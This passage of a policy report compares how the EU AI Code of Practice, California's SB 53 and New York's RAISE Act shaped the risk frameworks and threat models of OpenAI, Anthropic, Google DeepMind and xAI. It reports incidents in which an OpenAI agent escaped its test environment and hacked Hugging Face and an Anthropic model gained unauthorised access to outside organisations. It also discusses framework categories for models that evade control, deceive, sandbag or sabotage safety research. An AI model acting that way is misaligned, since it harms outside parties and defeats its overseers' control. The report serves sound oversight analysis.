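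The second document, the Model Report, gives the details for one model or several related ones. In it, the company describes the results of its risk modelling, gives its estimates of probability and severity, and explains in detail why it considers the risk acceptable. It must also include the relevant test results, an explanation of how it scored them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

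The AI Office receives the framework and the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security laws require in the Model Report. Companies must submit the framework within five business days of approving it, and the Model Report by the time they release the model. They may delay the report by up to 15 business days if they send an interim version and the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. The AI Office must keep confidential information secret.

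The public gets much less. Companies must publish summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report need only include "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards.

The developer in the hospital case could therefore send the AI Office a full description of the attack, the 6% success rate and the estimate of $1.2 billion a year, but publish only that it had assessed cyber offence and found the risk acceptable. The public version would leave out almost all of the seven elements in the private threat model.

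Companies have good reason to keep some of this private, since a detailed account of how a model gets a gang past its bottleneck would help real gangs. That argument is much weaker for estimates of the harm's size and likelihood. An attacker learns little from an estimate that damage could increase sixfold, but an outside expert could use it to challenge the company's decision.

This confidentiality also makes the Code's effect hard to measure, because a company's private scenarios may have improved even if its public framework stays vague. Signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why they revised the framework, which could help to trace the cause of changes. But the changelog is part of the framework, so the public may see only a summary of it too.

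### Harmful manipulation as a test case

OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed how their frameworks treat manipulation in opposite directions within six months, one before the final Code and one after it. This makes manipulation the best available test of whether the Code affected public frameworks.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". It mentions persuasion, deception and personal targeting as methods, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. The definition loosely describes a capability, a route and a target for companies to start from, but it doesn't specify an actor, a test or a likelihood.

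OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered persuasion. It set levels by how persuasive a model's content was, the highest being a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The entry hinted at routes and targets, such as interference in elections, but did not specify an actor or a likelihood.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on April 15, 2025, dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new version tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and a slow change in public opinion fits these criteria badly.

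Several of the criteria match those Meta had published two months earlier, which suggests that OpenAI was paying attention to a competitor. It clearly wasn't adapting its list of risks to the coming European Code, whose third draft had appeared the month before.

The other changes in version 2 were modest. OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two, High and Critical, and made the automation of AI research a separate category. For biology, it now compared the help a model gives beginners with the tools available in 2021, which is a clearer baseline. The biological entry still has five of the seven elements. The cyber entry still has six, although it describes the capability more clearly, as removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

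Three months later, the final Code required signatories to treat manipulation as a risk, and OpenAI signed. The company brought the category back only in a separate compliance document written for regulators, not in its Preparedness Framework. Because OpenAI had earlier removed the risk by choice, this is strong evidence that the Code caused its return.

However, the new category is less specific than the one OpenAI had removed, because it has no example tiers. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four listed risks, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail privately, or it may not yet meet the requirement.

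Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on September 22, 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "high stakes contexts" over the course of their interactions with it, and so cause severe harm. This definition describes a capability and, loosely, how the harm would happen, whom it would affect and how large it would be. It does not specify who would use the model, what test result would show that a model has reached the threshold, or how likely the harm is.

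The Code probably influenced the name and timing of this addition, while much of the substance came from work that Google DeepMind had already done. Google had signed the Code, and the addition came ten weeks after the Code was published. Both texts also use the same name for the risk, refer to high stakes and emphasize repeated interaction. But Google DeepMind attributed the threshold to its own research on how generative AI manipulates people. That is credible, since it had told the British government in 2023 that it was developing tests for persuasion.

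The rest of version 3 does not suggest that the Code made public threat models more specific. The biological threshold no longer mentions a "mass casualty event" and now refers to help for actors with low to medium resources in "reference scenarios" that could cause harm at "severe scale". Google DeepMind does not describe those scenarios in the threshold. The new cyber threshold omits the tenfold reduction in cost and no longer specifies an attacker, route or target.

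The phrase "reference scenarios" suggests that Google DeepMind has more detailed threat models than it publishes. A company that follows the Code could easily end up with a framework like this, in which it relies more on scenarios but does not publish them. The Code would have allowed Google DeepMind to keep the old definitions, though, so it did not cause the loss of public detail.

### Enforcement since August 2026

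The duties for advanced models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. It began by discussing risk assessments with companies in what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission regards these dialogues as its first choice and expected them to intensify once it had formal powers.

Those powers took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules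 and new transparency requirements*. It did not delay the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. However, enforcement begins in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond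 to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

None of the topics Virkkunen described concerns the number or detail of risk scenarios. The extra questions may cover them, but the AI Office has not publicly tested what "appropriate" means, so companies still have little guidance on whether one sentence about criminals is enough.

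The most serious cases so far came from incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On September 11, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

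*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office's questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

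These incidents, in which the model itself harmed outside companies through a safety test, should also lead to new scenarios. Under the Code, signatories must reconsider their frameworks after serious incidents that suggest a risk is no longer acceptable, and must update a Model Report if an incident materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. Any new scenarios would go into those confidential reports.

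Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. But the Code expects signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If the lawyers are right, a company could promise under the Code to model the risks of its own tests, and the AI Office would struggle to enforce that promise.

Staffing is another constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The chairs and vice-chairs behind the chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also helps the AI Office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office will need people who know how biological and cyber attacks work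 to judge whether a scenario is realistic, as well as people who can check that a report is complete.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that better access won't be enough, because companies still partly set the criteria that the AI Office enforces. They decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices without prescribing them. Even a short public list of the attackers, targets and routes in a company's threat model would let outsiders see what it had left out, without giving anyone instructions for an attack.

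## California's SB 53 and the frameworks written to comply with it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework under the law, but they don't have to write any risk scenarios. The EU Code, by contrast, requires developers to write scenarios and lets them keep most of the detail private.

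The clearest additions in the frameworks that xAI and OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 are the law's figures for the size of the harm and more detail on internal procedures. The law seems to have added little about who would carry out an attack or how. It lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own framework, which may discourage precise promises.

### Who has to publish, and about which harms

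SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must publish a framework.

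The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Other major developers were likely to follow soon. DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

A framework under SB 53 has to deal with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

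- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

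This defines the size of the harm more precisely than most frameworks had. It also sets a much lower threshold than the first versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, which referred to hundreds of billions of dollars. As a threat model, though, it lacks detail. It describes the capability only loosely and treats the model itself as the actor in two of the three kinds of incident, but it includes no target, test or estimate of likelihood.

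The definition can also miss serious attacks, such as the earlier example of a gang that used a model to hold a hospital-payments company to ransom. The gang's members ran the operation themselves, so a developer could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight and fell outside the cyber entry. The $1 billion loss would also fall just short, because the law requires more than $1 billion. Twelve separate attacks costing $100 million each would total $1.2 billion, but no single incident would be large enough. A developer may still cover such attacks in its framework, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require it to.

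### What a framework must describe

A large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects. Most concern procedure: the standards it follows, its safeguards, its reviews before release, its use of outside assessors, its updates to the framework, the security of its model weights, its response to incidents and its internal governance.

The second subject on the list is the most relevant to threat models. Developers must describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers. It is hard to describe them without naming a capability and some kind of test, but a developer can do so without naming an attacker, a target or a route, or setting a pass mark for the test.

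The tenth subject on the law's list comes closest to a scenario. Developers must explain how they manage risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. This identifies an actor (the model) and the beginning of a route to harm. The law does not require developers to write a scenario or estimate how likely one is.

SB 53's lack of disclosure standards was deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

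They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Summaries of the risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and stay confidential.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make it easier to learn why a threat model changed. But a developer can make the change before it tells the public, and the law doesn't specify what makes a justification adequate.

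The redaction rules give developers a reason to omit an attack scenario rather than redact part of it. A developer may redact material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A developer that blacks out even two steps of a detailed scenario takes on these duties, which it could avoid by leaving the scenario out.

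Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Failing to publish a compliant framework is a violation, as is failing to follow it. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

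### The veto of SB 1047

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to build in a shutdown mechanism, hire independent auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it focused on the largest models, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings, and said that regulation should be based on evidence. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

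Legislators weakened the new bill too. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Removing the audits probably did more to reduce the pressure for specificity, since an auditor can only check whether a company follows its framework if the framework states clearly what the company must do.

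### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* on December 19, 2025. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyber offence, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic said it would use the framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice.

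The most important change is that Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers for evaluating cyber offence, as it does for all the risks it covers. Anthropic had dropped the cyber misuse threshold from its voluntary policy in October 2024. SB 53 is a likely cause of the change, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks. The EU Code also requires tiers for cyber offence, but it requires them for harmful manipulation too, which Anthropic's announcement does not mention. This suggests that Anthropic wrote the framework mainly to comply with SB 53.

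For biological weapons, the law gave Anthropic less reason to add detail. Anthropic was still using the voluntary policy's CBRN-3 threshold when it tightened its safeguards in May 2025. That threshold already included an actor and the outline of a route to harm, neither of which SB 53 requires. Anthropic described much of the compliance framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

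### xAI before and after the law

xAI's documents allow a closer comparison. The company had published a framework in August 2025, and xAI (2025) revised it on December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect. The new version states that it complies with the law.

The December version's threat model is almost the same as August's. The biological section has the same critical steps, from planning an attack to handling the pathogen, though xAI no longer says how many there are. In August the company was "still working on identifying enforceable critical steps" for cyberattacks, and the December version repeats the phrase. Both versions name the same benchmarks and require that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before release. This limit is precise, but it tests whether the safeguards work, not whether the model has a dangerous ability.

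The threat model changed mainly in the size of the harm. In August, xAI set its own figures of a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December, it replaced them with the term "Catastrophic Risk" and copied California's definition into a footnote.

The copied definition covers smaller disasters but fits the rest of the document less well. xAI's misuse section is about people who use a model to attack others, but the statute's cyber entry covers only attacks a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which is closer to loss of control. xAI still considers loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", so the definition includes a kind of incident for which the company has no detailed scenario.

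xAI also added several procedures that match items on California's list. They include references to national and international standards, encryption and access controls for model weights, regular audits of whether staff follow the framework, and ways to detect incidents. These additions are strong evidence that SB 53 shaped the revision, but they concern how the company manages risk. The description of the risk itself barely changed.

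xAI (2026) made much larger changes in the version dated June 30, 2026. It removed the biological steps, the named benchmarks and the numerical limits. The company now says it has developed scenarios that list the causes, harms and safeguards for its most significant risks, but it did not include them in the framework. It uses the EU Code's terms throughout and cites the Code in footnotes.

The cyber section, by contrast, became more informative. It names independent attackers and state-level adversaries, and describes how models could help them do reconnaissance, write exploits, and plan and run a campaign. xAI acknowledges that frontier models can already provide "meaningful uplift" in these tasks.

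### OpenAI's document for two jurisdictions

OpenAI did not publish its *Frontier Governance Framework* until May 28, 2026. OpenAI presents it as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

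The table compares the documents by the same rules as the earlier tables. xAI's August 2025 version would have the same totals as its December version.

| Element | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Loose | Biological: loose; cyber: independent attackers and state-level groups | Biological: novices and experts; cyber: small organisations |
| Model capability | Biological: detailed help with listed steps; cyber: finding and chaining exploits | Biological: loose; cyber: help with stages of an attack | Biological: enables known or novel threats; cyber: automates attacks and finds unknown flaws |
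| Route | Biological: steps in making a weapon; cyber: none | Loose | Loose |
| Target | Biological: loose; cyber: critical infrastructure | Biological: none; cyber: infrastructure and national security systems | Biological: none; cyber: hardened and critical systems |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Loose | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Test | Loose | Loose | Loose |
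| Likelihood | None | None | None |
| **Biological total (of which loose)** | **6 (3)** | **5 (5)** | **5 (2)** |
| **Cyber total (of which loose)** | **5 (2)** | **6 (3)** | **6 (2)** |

OpenAI's totals are the same as for the second version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and xAI's June framework contains a similar statement. Neither company published an estimate, so the likelihood category remains empty.

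OpenAI took its figures for the size of the harm from the statute, but it refers only to "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI gives this as one example of severe harm, so leaving out injuries may have no practical effect.

A bigger problem is that the compliance document includes harms more than a hundred times smaller than those in OpenAI's 2023 framework, but its upper two cyber tiers still repeat the Preparedness Framework's thresholds. A model that automates whole attacks could easily cause $1 billion in damage, so those tiers may be strict enough for both sizes of harm. But a less capable model might cause that much damage too, and OpenAI doesn't explain why its second tier is the right threshold for the smaller harm.

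OpenAI also copied the statute's list of crimes into its definition of loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Nobody could design a test from that phrase, because it gives only the category of the result. The tiers beneath it are more useful. For example, the second tier includes a model that can hide flaws in software well enough to survive expert review, and the third includes one that can acquire resources while people are trying to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Both California and the EU require developers to address loss of control, so either requirement could have prompted the tiers.

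Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had public frameworks before SB 53 took effect, as METR noted in December 2025. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the latest frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. SB 53 allows the first two gaps because it requires developers to describe their thresholds and how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require numerical thresholds or independent assessors.

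### Does liability make frameworks vaguer?

There are good reasons to expect SB 53 to make frameworks more precise. The law requires developers to describe their thresholds in public, avoid misleading statements and justify material changes. Anthropic argued that it stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. A precise threshold can also protect a company, since nobody can plausibly accuse it of ignoring a threshold its model clearly hasn't reached.

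A developer is liable only for breaking its own promises. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that completes a simulated attack in more than 10% of attempts. If it then releases a model that succeeds in 12%, it has broken the law. If another company promises "appropriate safeguards" for models that pose "significant" risk and releases the same model, the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation. The law sets no minimum standard that would rule out such a vague promise.

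Weak monitoring adds to this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Journalists and watchdogs can spot a broken promise most easily when it is precise, so the companies with the clearest frameworks are the most exposed to enforcement.

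Liability should affect some elements of a threat model more than others. A company that sets a test with a pass mark, or ties a safeguard to a particular capability, makes a promise it could be accused of breaking, whereas describing an attacker or a target commits it to very little. If fear of liability is shaping frameworks, tests and safeguards should become vaguer while descriptions of attackers stay as specific or become more so.

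xAI's December 2025 framework does not fit this prediction. The company kept its limit of one in 20 restricted questions, along with a limit on how often its models may lie under pressure, even though both were about to become enforceable.

The June 2026 version fits much better. It dropped both limits but improved its descriptions of cyberattackers. Even the removal of the biological steps fits, because they were promises as well as descriptions. xAI had said it restricted its models from giving detailed help with each step, so a user who got Grok to explain one could have accused the company of breaking its framework.

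However, the EU Code explains the missing steps at least as well, since it lets companies keep their scenarios confidential and xAI's new text closely follows its procedure. xAI may also have decided that publishing the steps it blocks would help attackers too much. Liability under SB 53 could have contributed, but xAI's text alone can't show how much. The maximum fine is small for a company of xAI's size, so xAI was probably more concerned about the embarrassment of a public breach.

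### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the law came from the Midas Project, the watchdog that had criticised xAI's draft. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In the system card, which describes the model and its test results, OpenAI said it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

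The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The safeguards are meant to prevent models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that the model had not shown this ability in the company's tests, and that internal experts agreed.

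Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that he did not find the wording ambiguous after reading the relevant documents. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

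OpenAI's claim about autonomy is hard to check. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Its system card describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". OpenAI may mean something more demanding by long-range autonomy, but without a definition and a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model falls short of it.

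The dispute partly supports both predictions. The High threshold was clear enough for outsiders to notice a possible breach within days, as supporters of publication would hope. But OpenAI could then use the vagueness of the framework's next sentence as a defence. Its explanation narrowed the rule by adding a second condition, which depends on an ability the company can't yet measure well.

No court has decided who was right. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which only has to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

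In May, OpenAI named its new compliance document as its framework under SB 53. The document omits the disputed promise and says only that OpenAI tailors its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate". If this is the only document that SB 53 makes binding, a similar release today might violate the Preparedness Framework without breaking the law.

OpenAI may have separated its voluntary policy from its compliance document because of the dispute, but Anthropic had already done the same before the law took effect. Both companies also had a reason unrelated to the dispute, since they can revise a voluntary policy as the science changes, while a compliance document has to follow the statute.

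Separating the documents may not limit a company's liability. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which could describe the voluntary policies too. OpenAI writes that its two documents "together describe" its practices. The law's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk also applies wherever the company makes them. But if separation does limit liability, the more ambitious and precise promises will tend to end up in the voluntary policies, which nobody can enforce.

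The same problem arose again in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical cyber capability. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level. The compliance document has a similar top tier for cyber but attaches no particular safeguard to it, and allows OpenAI to approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable.

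Attorneys general from several states did respond to that incident. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) in August, they criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure and isolated. Their criticism did not depend on how anyone interpreted a capability threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Her memorandum complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The complaint was about the bill's wording, not companies' threat models. Hochul signed the final version on March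 27, 2026.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, report safety incidents and, according to Davis Polk, file disclosures with the state. The revenue threshold is $500 million, as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original version. A developer that already complies with SB 53 would therefore have little reason to rewrite its threat models for New York.

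The RAISE Act's more important addition is a regulator that can write rules, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California has no close equivalent. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions that decide which companies and models the law covers. If New York's office can make rules about what frameworks contain, it could require developers to name attackers, routes and tests without a new law.

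CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Developers don't publish estimates of likelihood, so a rule that followed this pattern would not require them.

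## Revisions in 2026 and the pressures that compete with regulation

A company that keeps a separate compliance document has more freedom to rewrite its voluntary framework. Anthropic used that freedom in February 2026 to revise its policy, which now describes some threats more precisely but promises less about what the company will do when a model becomes capable of them. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework when a model reached the highest cyber threshold in August, and the company had to work out quickly what that threshold required.

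None of the four outside pressures explains these changes well. Test results, competition between developers and US government policy probably all contributed, and the evidence is better for the first two.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. Anthropic removed language from the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), that described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A table in the new policy lists two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry would need.

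Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry are nearly the same for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025, and expects these to meet the industry standard. The commitments and recommendations differ much more for models that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that using the model or stealing its weights will not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, better testing and published reports.

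The policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by an AI system, and automated research. Sabotage is a new category, which includes a model manipulating how its developer trains the next model or tampering with evidence about its own safety.

The policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons. It also omits cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed for further investigation since 2024. Anthropic didn't explain either removal. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, suggests that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

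Anthropic's definition of catastrophe fits that explanation. The first version of the policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current text refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves legal definitions to the compliance documents. A cyberattack that caused $2 billion in property damage could be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall far short of Anthropic's definition. California's figures have therefore not influenced how much harm the voluntary policy counts as catastrophic, and its definition is vaguer than it was in 2023.

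### Two thresholds that became more precise

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, in version 3.3. The table compares the February wording with the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published in July, using the same rules as the earlier tables.

| Element | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
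| Actor | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Model capability | Significant help in making and deploying weapons | Replaces a scarce, world-leading specialist |
| Route | None | Design, validation, formulation and dissemination of the agent |
| Target | None | None |
| Size of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
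| Test | None | Loose |
| Likelihood | None | None |
| **Total (of which loose)** | **3 (0)** | **5 (1)** |

The February threshold depended on the word "significantly". Under the July text, a model crosses the threshold if a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A biosecurity researcher could design a study to test this, although Anthropic doesn't specify what result would show that a model had crossed the threshold. The new wording also covers less destructive weapons, because it drops the requirement that they be far worse than COVID-19.

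Anthropic said it made the change to reflect the threat more accurately. This is probably the real reason, since no law required the new wording and the EU Code would have let the company keep that detail confidential.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research went through three definitions in less than five months. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The two differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

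The July version gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is AI progress at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It counts only if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

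Anthropic gives an example of what twice as fast means. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined yearly gain is:

3 × 3 = 9 times

At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, so the gain would be:

9 × 9 = 81 times

The July version also excludes a case that earlier versions left unclear. Suppose human researchers alone would now achieve only a threefold gain each year, but AI tools raise it to the usual ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it is trying to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and progress here is steady.

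These definitions are much more precise than most in the published frameworks, but the second is very hard to apply. Anthropic has to estimate how quickly AI would have progressed without automation and how much of the difference automation caused. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Threat models in Risk Reports

Much of the detail about threats is now supposed to appear outside the policy, in Risk Reports that Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it chose its threat models, describe them, present the test results and safeguards for each model, assess the remaining risk, and argue that the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally.

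Risk Reports could therefore give the public information that companies give the EU's AI Office in confidence. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents seem broadly consistent with what the EU Code and SB 53 require companies to give regulators. But the idea at least partly predates those requirements. Anthropic traces it to a May 2025 report on its safeguards, published two months before the final Code and four months before California passed SB 53. The legal duties may have made the reports easier to produce, since Anthropic had to do similar work anyway.

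Each Risk Report must cover at least the threat models in the policy. These do not include cyberattacks by criminals, so Anthropic could publish a complete report without the hospital-payments scenario or anything like it.

The public version may also omit sensitive details. Since July, Anthropic has had to acknowledge each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review.

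A count that covers only the policy will miss any elements that Anthropic publishes only in Risk Reports. But describing a safeguard in a report commits the company to less than setting a threshold in a policy used to. Anthropic says it will keep to the safeguards it describes in a report or disclose noteworthy changes, usually in the next report.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

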